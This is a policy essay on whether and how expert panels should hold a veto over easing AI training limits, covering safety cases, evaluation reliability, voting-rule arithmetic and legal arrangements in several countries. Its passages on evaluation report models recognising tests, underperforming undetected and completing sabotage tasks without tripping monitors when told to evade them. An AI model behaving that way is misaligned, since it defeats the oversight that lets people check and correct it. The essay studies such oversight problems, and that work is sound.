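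Even a good measure would not satisfy people who object for other reasons. Many governments would have opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were. Some people likewise oppose superintelligence because they think it would put too many people out of work or give a few companies too much power, and proof that developers could control it would not change their minds. A law could handle those objections separately by giving the technical body a veto on safety and leaving the other questions to a legislature. Otherwise the experts may, like Hammond's committee, spend years meeting a condition that was never the real obstacle.

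Mistakes in these fields could usually be corrected, at least for the future. NIH could restore strict containment in its next revision. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal came too late for many patients, but it stopped further exposure. Nobody can recall published model weights, so the option-value argument for delay is stronger for them than for most drugs. Evasion also matters more with AI. Norway could hunt several hundred minke whales a year without undoing the recovery of other species, but one country that trained an uncontrollable model could endanger everyone.

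Experts relaxed the rules most smoothly where commercial pressure was weakest. In 1975 the biologists at Asilomar had careers and grants at stake, but the biotechnology industry barely existed. Genentech, which first used the technique to make human insulin, was founded the following year. By 1979 companies were already asking the NIH committee for permission to grow larger cultures than its guidelines allowed. The AI industry is already well established, and many of the experts work for the companies that want permission.

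Like the FDA, a technical body for AI might well need fees from developers to pay for enough testers. The drug reforms suggest that these fees can shorten delays without weakening the veto, as long as the law does not also force reviewers to choose between meeting a deadline and finishing the tests.

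## Can experts tell when loosening is safe, and how many should have to agree?

Experts can often show that an AI system is unsafe, but current tests rarely let them show that one is safe. A panel with a veto would therefore have to vote on incomplete evidence, and its members would probably start from very different views of the danger. The result would depend heavily on how many objections it takes to block a request and whether the members tend to make the same mistakes.

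### What an expert would have to certify

The usual format for this judgement is a safety case, the structured argument that Hastings-Woodhouse's board would require at each checkpoint. Engineers already write safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as having four parts: an objective, a scope, an argument and supporting evidence. The objective must be that the system is safe enough, so a developer cannot meet it merely by following a design standard or running the latest tests. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a model that answers customers' questions would not cover the same model when it writes and runs code.

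Suppose the developer that wants to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations claims that its staff could use the finished model for a year without losing control of it, because monitoring software would catch any attempt by the model to exceed its permissions. As evidence, the developer cites a trial in which the software caught 95% of the violations that testers had planted in the current model's work. An expert would have to judge whether real violations would look like the planted ones, and whether the software would do as well against a more capable model. Whether 95% is good enough is partly a political question, so a legislature could set the tolerable level of risk in advance.

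A safety case works better for judging one system than for judging a change to a general limit. If a government raises the limit for everyone, the experts have to vouch for models that nobody has built, including some from developers whose safeguards they have never seen. If it exempts one developer's training run, they have a specific system to examine. Their consent might also have to lapse if the system changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats the safety case as a document that engineers maintain throughout a system's life, so a developer that gave its model new tools would have to revise the argument.

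### What current tests can support

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report concludes that current methods for assessing what models can do and how they tend to behave are unreliable.

One reason is that models can sometimes recognise a test. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic found significant rates in its Mythos 5 model and said the model does not always mention its suspicion in its written reasoning, so counting mentions would underestimate the rate. A good result is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being tested, although recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because of it.

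Testers can make some tests realistic enough to avoid this problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute asked models to tell its test records from records of real use. On ordinary coding tasks, they did little better than chance. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could pick out the tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. Sabotage is the kind of behaviour a technical body would most need to rule out. Newer models may also be better at telling tests from real use.

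*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem mathematically. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input has a certain feature, which occurs in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real ones. If ε is much smaller than δ, testing the model from outside reveals little about how it will behave in use. In a made-up example where ε is one in 100,000 and δ is one in 100, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of seeing the feature even once. If the model then handles a million requests a day, about 10,000 of them will have the feature.

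Test results also depend on the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A model that behaved safely 95% of the time in one format might do so only 75% of the time in another, so a passing score is weak evidence of safety unless the test resembles the intended use.

Some tests are now too easy to measure the strongest models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the test material might have leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. A perfect score on either set would show a model's minimum ability, but not how much more it can do. While working on the newer set, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

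Evaluators can also learn from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks without triggering OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from adversarial tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a lower count is harder to interpret if the monitors also miss more. However, Forkast notes that monitors that look only at a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol.

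On this evidence, experts can support narrow claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, experts might certify that a model with a particular set of tools stayed within its permissions on coding tasks it did not recognise as tests. That could justify letting a developer's staff use the model under supervision, but not raising a training limit for the whole industry.

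### How far apart experts start

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this spread to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

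The sample probably underrepresents people who work at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. The question also covered any future AI, and researchers might agree more about a specific model if they could see its test results.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a narrower event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matched or surpassed the best humans. An expert who expects rapid progress therefore has reason to be much more cautious about easing a limit than one who expects slow progress, even if they agree about how dangerous each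 kind of AI would be.

Experts are very uncertain about the speed of progress. In spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, which is a high bar. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same panel, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

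Experts' record so far suggests that they underestimate progress. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecasting panel may have made a similar error over a few months. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was slightly below the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. Experts on a technical body who underestimate progress might consent to a training run because they expect a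 weaker model than the one it produces.

Two careful experts can also draw different conclusions from the same test. Suppose a test gives a clean result for 80% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, an expert who initially saw a 25% chance that the system was dangerous should lower that estimate to 11%, and one who started at 1% should lower it to 0.4%. If the law allows a risk of up to 1%, the first expert must object and the second may consent. Four independent clean results would lower the first expert's estimate to about 0.7%, so both could consent. But if the model recognised all four as tests, the results would provide little more evidence than a single one.

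### One objection or three

Suppose five independent experts vote on each request, and each objects to a dangerous easing with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. If one objection is enough to block a request, a dangerous easing passes only when all five experts miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.2%, so the panel blocks 99.8% of dangerous easings. But it also blocks 67.2% of safe ones, because the chance that nobody objects by mistake is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 32.8%.

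If blocking takes three objections, the panel stops 83.7% of dangerous easings and only 5.8% of safe ones. If two objections are enough, as they would be under Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority on a board of five, it stops 96.9% of dangerous easings and 26.3% of safe ones.

The best rule depends on the ratio of the harm a dangerous easing would do to the good a safe one would do. If one request in ten is dangerous and blocking a safe one loses its whole benefit, requiring three objections to block a request is better than requiring two unless the ratio is above about 14. Letting a single objection block a request makes sense only above about 130. The ratio was 5 in the earlier example of waiting a year, which favours three objections. Anyone who thinks the harm could include human extinction would put the ratio far above 130.

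Developers could get around the three-objection rule by resubmitting the same request. A dangerous request has a 16.3% chance of passing each time, so if the experts voted afresh five times, it would have a 59% chance of passing at least once. Under the one-objection rule, that chance would be about 1%. The law could require developers to present new evidence before resubmitting a request.

A one-objection rule also gives experts a reason to keep doubts to themselves. In 1998 the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors might do this when a conviction requires a unanimous vote. An expert who finds a worrying sign should put the chance that the easing is dangerous at 28%, again assuming that one request in ten is dangerous. But her objection changes the result only if the other four panel members consent. If their consent means that all four found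 nothing wrong, the chance falls below 1%, and she may consent too. If everyone reasons this way, the panel can approve a request that several members privately doubted. Asking members to record their findings before they learn how others will vote would make such doubts visible.

The law must also decide how to treat members who cannot form a view. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Members who can't judge in effect help the request pass if the panel counts objections, and help block it if the panel counts consents. Counting consents is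 closer to the purpose of an expert veto.

### When experts make the same mistake

Larger panels can make better decisions, but only under certain conditions. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter if each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and votes independently. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 25 experts like those in the example, a majority vote would stop about 98% of dangerous easings and block fewer than one safe easing in a thousand. But if one objection were enough to block an easing, the same experts would block 99.6% of safe ones.

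If voters are usually wrong, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes a majority less accurate. Suppose a model behaves well because it recognises when it is being tested, and each expert's chance of objecting to a dangerous easing drops to 0.4. A majority of five would stop only 32% of dangerous easings, and a majority of 25 would stop 15%. If one objection were enough to block an easing, five experts would still stop 92%. The case for letting a small minority block a request is therefore stronger when tests may be misleading.

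Independence is the harder condition to meet. Experts who trained in the same laboratories may have learned to overlook the same problems. If they all rely on the developer's safety case and run no tests of their own, any flaw in its data misleads all of them. If they work for the same company, or hope to, they also share a reason to approve its requests.

Suppose that half the time all five experts rely on the same flawed source and vote the same way, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Each expert is as accurate as before.

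| Objections needed to block | Dangerous easings stopped: independent experts | Dangerous easings stopped: shared source half the time | Safe easings blocked: independent experts | Safe easings blocked: shared source half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 84.9% | 67.2% | 43.6% |
| Two | 96.9% | 83.5% | 26.3% | 23.1% |
| Three | 83.7% | 76.8% | 5.8% | 12.9% |

Under the one-objection rule, the share of dangerous easings that pass rises from 0.2% to about 15%. The panel also blocks fewer safe easings, but only because five experts who vote as one have a single chance to object by mistake. Under the three-objection rule, the panel passes more dangerous easings and blocks more safe ones. Adding members would not solve the problem, because when the experts all rely on the same source, a hundred of them are no better than one. Even a huge panel that decided by majority would stop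 only 85% of dangerous easings.

AI evaluation already has this weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's AI evaluators for that model came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 3,220 valid answers from general-purpose language models to AI Impacts' question. The 10% in its title matches the median answer of the researchers surveyed in 2024. The models probably learned from much of the same text, perhaps including reports of earlier surveys, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as thousands of separate opinions.

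A technical body could make its members less likely to make the same mistakes by giving them different work. One might test the model, another might inspect the monitoring software, and a third might look for gaps in the safety case without seeing the others' results. Recruiting from outside the AI industry would also help, though people who don't share the industry's assumptions may also know less about the systems.

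### What "broad scientific consensus" could mean

The Statement on Superintelligence requires consensus. To make that a workable rule, a legislature would have to specify whose opinions count, what question they answer and how many must agree.

The wording of the question could decide the result. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. The equivalent date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply was 2042, 56 years earlier. The researchers could not fully explain the gap. A minister who could pick between two such questions might be able to get the answer they wanted.

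Low response rates create another problem. If 90% of those who answered a survey like this one considered a system safe, they would make up only about 9% of the people invited. A standing panel whose members had agreed in advance to vote would give a clearer result. Its threshold need not be very high. If each of 100 independent experts would consent to a safe loosening with probability 0.8, requiring 80 consents would block it about 44% of the time. A two-thirds rule would almost never block it and would still stop nearly every dangerous loosening. Errors shared among the experts would make both rules less reliable.

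In the Delphi method, experts rate a question anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This reduces the pressure to conform, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts used the method in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of AI risk, and judged that 18 of these risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress, but that survey counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity. A rule requiring expert consensus would need to define the harm as precisely as the threshold.

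Experts who agree about risk can still disagree about whether to proceed. AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% preferred a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The experts should therefore judge only whether a safety case shows that the risk is within the legal limit.

### A fixed test, a panel or both

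A law could instead ease a restriction once a system passes a fixed test. Developers would know what they had to achieve, and neither experts nor ministers could change the standard partway through. Company safety policies already do something similar by setting conditions in advance for halting development or deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Fixed tests work best when the result doesn't depend on a model's cooperation, for example when checking that logs are complete or that staff can shut a system down within a minute. They work less well for judging a model's intentions, since the model may recognise the test or have learned the answers in training. A panel can notice such problems and discount the result, but its decisions are less predictable, and a developer may reasonably complain if two similar requests get different answers.

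Using both the test and the panel could reduce the weaknesses of each. A request that failed the test would be blocked, and the panel would decide on the rest. Suppose that the test stops 60% of dangerous easings and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, independently of the panel. The test and the three-objection rule together would then stop 93.5% of dangerous easings and block 15.2% of safe ones. The panel would add nothing if the experts simply repeated the test's result.

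Lowering the pass mark would ease the restriction, so it should also need the experts' consent. The law would have to provide for tests that stop being informative, as ExploitBench did for Astra. Any developer could pass such a test if it still counted. But if the restriction stayed in place until the technical body wrote a replacement, the experts could block every request by never finishing it. Setting a deadline for the replacement, and letting the panel decide alone in the meantime, would prevent both problems.

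## Who would appoint the experts, and who could overrule them?

Elected officials would probably have to appoint the experts and have the power to overrule them. An expert veto is easiest to defend if a legislature decides how much risk to accept, the experts decide only whether a request stays within that level, and a later legislature can publicly revise the decision. In the United States, Congress could probably require a panel's consent before anyone eased a limit. But since June 2026, it has had little power to stop the president from dismissing the panel's members.

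### What expertise cannot settle

Suppose every expert agrees that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would probably lead to treatments that save a million lives. They can't decide whether to go ahead from their knowledge of AI alone. A patient with a fatal disease and a healthy 20-year-old might disagree about it even if both have the facts right. Training in computer science helps people estimate the risk, but it doesn't give them more right than anyone else to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under an absolute veto, a few people whom voters cannot remove would make that decision for everyone.

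Writing the tolerable level of risk into law doesn't completely answer this objection, because some choices that look technical also involve value judgements. For example, a panel that chose its own voting rule would be deciding how to weigh the harm of easing restrictions when that is dangerous against the benefit of easing them when it is safe.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, shares much of this worry. In *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023), a set of slides on his book of the same name, he argues that unelected people hold too much government power. He values legitimacy because it helps a system of government survive its inevitable failures. Courts can restrain an agency that abuses its power, but Tucker denies in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that they can cure a democratic deficit.

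Tucker still accepts delegation under conditions he set out in the book in 2018. He would delegate only when the legislature can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, elected governments have trouble keeping to it, and the agency's methods are likely to work. The agency must not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and loses. It must also explain its decisions in public, with oversight from a legislative committee. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* considers the criteria broad enough to apply well beyond economics and finance.

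A veto over AI clearly meets only one of Tucker's conditions for delegation, that governments have trouble keeping to the goal. A legislature could set a goal, such as keeping the yearly chance of losing control of AI below one in 10,000, but nobody could measure whether the experts were achieving it. Public preferences are far from settled, current tests are unreliable, and a training limit affects which companies prosper. Tucker's conditions therefore support limiting the veto to particular training runs or exemptions and leaving the broader questions to the legislature.

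### Central banks and the cautious delegate

Central banks are the best-studied case of elected governments handing a decision to experts. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government could appoint a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did, as a remedy for the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott had described.

In a simple version of his model, employment rises when inflation is higher than people expected, and random shocks, *u*, also push it up or down. The government wants employment to be *k* above its normal level. If the public gives inflation a weight of 1 and the banker gives it a weight of *A*, the banker chooses inflation of

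*k*/*A* − *u*/(1 + *A*).

People come to expect the first part, so it creates no jobs. The second part cushions the shocks. A more cautious banker reduces both. The table shows the public's loss when *k* is 1 and the shocks have a variance of 1. The loss is squared inflation plus the squared gap between actual and desired employment, leaving out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Cost of expected inflation | Cost of shocks | Total |
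|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best banker here is about three times as averse to inflation as the public. A banker who cared only about inflation would do worse, because he would ignore recessions. By analogy, a government might choose AI experts who are somewhat more cautious than voters, but it should avoid people who would refuse every request regardless of the evidence.

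Early evidence supported central bank independence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. A year earlier, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had studied 72 countries and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. Legal independence evidently did little to lower inflation if presidents kept replacing the governor.

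Critics doubt that central bank independence causes low inflation, even in rich countries. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation could produce both independence and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. If these critics are right, an expert veto over AI might last only as long as powerful groups wanted restraint anyway.

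A government may also want independent experts for selfish reasons. In the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker suggests that a left-wing government made the Bank of England independent because voters might otherwise have feared that the government would mismanage monetary policy. A party with close ties to AI companies could similarly use an expert veto to reassure voters about how it would handle AI.

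### How the Treasury can overrule the Bank of England

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. It leaves the decisions to the Monetary Policy Committee, which originally had nine members. The Chancellor, who heads the Treasury, appointed four of them, and they had to have relevant knowledge and experience. A Treasury official could attend and speak but not vote, according to the Bank.

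The Treasury can still take over monetary policy by order in a crisis. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) identifies this as one of four powers of direction over the Bank. Under section 19 of the Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998), the Treasury must first consult the Bank's Governor and be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require the order. The Bank's usual objectives do not apply while the order is in force, so nobody can blame the committee for missing them.

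An order made on 1 March would take effect at once. It would lapse after 28 March unless both Houses of Parliament had approved it, and after 31 May even with their approval. The 28 days exclude any time when either House is on a break of more than four days, so an order made just before a six-week recess could last ten weeks without a vote.

That timetable would work badly for an AI override. The hypothetical developer described earlier performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. If a minister set aside the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations just before a six-week recess, the developer would exceed it on day 39, a month before Parliament had to vote. Parliament could not then erase knowledge of a dangerous model, whereas the Bank could reverse an unwise change in interest rates, though not all of its effects. An override that eases an AI restriction should therefore take effect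 only after the legislature approves it.

### Experts with something to gain

Few people can judge a safety case for a frontier model, and many of these experts work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to join them. The hope of a job can influence decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners had granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defended the agency's targets had pursued cases more aggressively on the whole, perhaps to show their skill. Members of a panel with a veto would be more like the examiners, because they would grant or refuse requests from possible employers.

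*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests rules for a panel that would only write reports. Its main committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a company or government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, but former employees could join. Industry would comment through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. These rules would let the panel draw on industry knowledge, but their definition of a conflict does not mention shares. A former employee with a large holding in a developer could gain more from an approval than a junior engineer who still works there, so a law creating a veto should require members to sell such shares.

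Conflicts of interest can also make experts too strict. A member with shares in one developer could profit by blocking a rival, and a member who has spent years warning of disaster may be reluctant to certify that a system is safe.

Asking members with conflicts of interest to step aside can stop the voting rule from working as intended. Suppose two of five members step aside. If a request needs four consents, the remaining three can never approve it. If two objections are enough to block a request, then under the earlier assumptions the remaining three would stop only 78% of dangerous easings, compared with 97% for the full panel. Reserve members could fill the empty places.

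### Ministers, academies, lotteries and rival states

Voters can hold a government responsible for the experts it appoints, but a government that dislikes one panel's answer can appoint a more agreeable panel. Staggered terms slow this down. If one of five members leaves each year and two objections block a request, a government facing five firm objectors would need four years to replace four of them and get its request approved.

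Scientific academies could appoint the experts. They are more independent of ministers and better at recognising competence, but they choose their own members, so voters would elect neither the experts holding the veto nor the people who appointed them. Academies might also favour senior professors over engineers who have recently trained a large model. Instead of making the appointments themselves, they could supply a shortlist from which the government had to choose.

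Drawing members by lot from a qualified pool makes it hard to pack a panel. If approval requires four votes from a panel of five, and 30% of the pool would approve anything, a random panel would include at least four such people only about 3% of the time. But if 20% of the pool would object to everything, about 26% of random panels would include at least two such people, enough to block every request. Drawing a new panel for each request would prevent one unlucky panel from blocking everything for years. Whoever decided which experts qualified for the pool would still have much of the power of appointment.

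Rival states could each name some of the members. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has settled disputes between the two countries since 1981, has three members from each side and three from elsewhere. On a five-member AI panel with two Americans, two Chinese and a neutral chair, who held the veto would depend on the voting rule. If two objections could block a request, either government's appointees could block it on their own. If three were needed, the chair would often have the deciding vote. Members would also need protection from recall. The Director-General in MIRI's earlier treaty draft has no such protection.

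### Could Congress create the veto?

The US Constitution restricts who may appoint federal "officers". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), these are people who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint them.

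Members of a panel that could stop the government from easing a limit would almost certainly be officers of the United States, so Congress could not appoint them. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Election Commission could not exercise most of its powers while members of Congress appointed some of its commissioners. An academy could probably suggest names if an official made the final choice. A lottery could not appoint officers, but it might assign requests among officers the president had already appointed.

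Congress might try to avoid these rules by recruiting new experts for each request. In 1890 the Court held that an expert whom a customs collector chose to value particular goods was not an officer, because he had no lasting post. But courts have treated some temporary posts as offices, and seats on a panel that did the same job repeatedly would probably count as offices too.

The closest American precedent is the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical volunteers. It only gave advice until 2010, when Congress required most private health plans to cover certain services it recommended. The statute declares its members independent and, "to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, but only because the health secretary could dismiss members at will and block their recommendations, according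 to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court’s Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025). If a cabinet secretary supervised an AI panel on the same terms, the secretary could replace any expert who refused consent.

Congress could instead make the experts principal officers, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) leaves them exposed to dismissal by the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3. It reasoned that making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies are executive powers, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise them. The experts' power to decide whether a company may exceed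 a training limit looks very similar to these.

The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception so far. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection, and held that the president must give governors notice and a hearing before removing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) traces this exception to the national banks of the early republic. AI regulation has no comparable precedent. Congress could try giving the veto to an expert tribunal, but the Court has not decided whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can have similar protection.

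Congress can still limit what a president gains by dismissing members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could set a quorum or require a supermajority for an agency to act. This slows most agencies down, but it suits a body whose inaction leaves a restriction in place. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to ease a limit, and two members refuse. If the president dismisses them, the remaining three still cannot ease it until the Senate confirms at least one more willing member. The law would need to bar acting members from voting, and the president might still fill a seat temporarily during a long Senate recess.

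That would give the Senate much of the veto's power. It also wouldn't stop a president from leaving the limit in place and telling officials not to enforce it, because the Court treats decisions about how aggressively to pursue legal action as part of executive power.

Congress could not solve the problem by giving the veto to a private academy or evaluator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. In 2025 the Court allowed a private company to prepare figures for a federal agency because the company's recommendations had no effect without the agency's approval. A private body's refusal to ease an AI limit, however, would bind the government without that approval. A developer can still give a committee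 power over the developer's own releases, as OpenAI has done, because that involves no federal authority.

These limits apply to the federal government. A state such as California could protect experts under its own constitution, unless Congress passed a law that overrode the state law.

### Technical regulators in China

Chinese regulators can act forcefully against companies, but they are not independent of the Communist Party. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. By law, the central bank needs approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, to change interest rates. A technical body for AI that tried to overrule the national leadership would have no court or legislature to protect it.

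Even within the state, a Chinese technical body could be competent and hard for companies to mislead. China's nuclear safety regulator is part of the state, and international inspectors visit some of the country's civil nuclear sites. Local officials may be harder to control than the companies. After 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution to protect local industry until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The technical body would need similar backing from the central government if a province wanted to protect a successful AI company.

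*Slaughter* narrows the contrast with the United States, because an American president, too, could probably dismiss experts who refused consent. The president would have to do so in public, however, and might have to persuade the Senate to confirm replacements. A treaty that relied on independent experts in either country would therefore be fragile without foreign inspectors.

### Ways to overrule the experts

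Who should be able to overrule the experts depends on why the government disagrees with them. If ministers accept the experts' estimate of the danger but think the benefits justify the risk, the disagreement is about values and the legislature should settle it. If ministers think the estimate is wrong, another group of experts is better placed to judge.

Requiring a supermajority in the legislature to overrule the experts keeps their veto strong in most circumstances. Even Labour's landslide in 2024 gave it only 411 of the 650 seats in the British House of Commons, short of the 434 needed for two-thirds. But one Parliament cannot firmly bind the next. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to win the two-thirds vote that the law then required for an early election, so it passed a new Act by simple majority and held the election. In the United States, Congress would need an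 ordinary law to override the experts, either signed by the president or passed over a presidential veto by two-thirds of both houses. It could not use a resolution of its own, because the Supreme Court rejected such legislative vetoes in 1983.

Morse and colleagues also propose requiring a supermajority to overrule their advisory panel. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of a 40-country council (27 members) voted to change it, though any country could add a dissenting footnote. A similar rule for AI limits would prevent any single government from overruling the experts, but 27 countries could outvote the two that train the most capable models.

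A duty to publish reasons would restrain a minister more if the reasons had to include numbers. For example, the minister might have to write that the experts put the chance of losing control at 3%, that the legal limit is 1%, and that the government accepts the extra risk. Voters could then at least see the value judgement.

Experts could instead have a power to delay, like Britain's House of Lords, which can hold up most bills for about a year before the Commons can pass them without its consent. For AI, a year's delay might be nearly as strong as an absolute veto. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer that wanted to use 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations when the limit was 10<sup>27</sup> could get the same result within that limit by the time the delay ended.

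A second panel could hear appeals against refusals. Suppose each panel has five independent experts, any two of whom can block a request to ease a restriction, and a request fails only if both panels block it. On the earlier assumptions, one panel alone would block 96.9% of dangerous requests and 26.3% of safe ones. With the appeal, those figures would fall to 93.9% and 6.9%, so it would weaken the veto slightly but correct most of its needless refusals.

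A single ten-member panel that blocked requests when five members objected would do slightly better than the two panels, at 95.3% and 3.3%, but it would occupy ten scarce experts on every request, while the second panel would meet only for appeals. The second panel would need to run its own tests instead of rereading the first panel's evidence. The government should not be able to choose the second panel's members after seeing the first panel's refusal, because it could then pick people likely to give the answer it wanted.

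## What emergency powers over AI do governments have or seek?

The European Union and the United States can already restrict AI models by law. The European procedure is slow, and the American one, export control, mainly restricts foreigners' access. A bill in Congress and recommendations in California would allow faster orders to shut a model down. Officials would make the decision under all four arrangements. Experts have their strongest formal role in the EU, where a scientific panel can issue an alert that can lead to an investigation.

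### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission chooses a panel of scientists who have relevant expertise and are independent of AI developers. They must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. The panel can do this without proof if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs among the "models with systemic risk", which the Act regulates most strictly.

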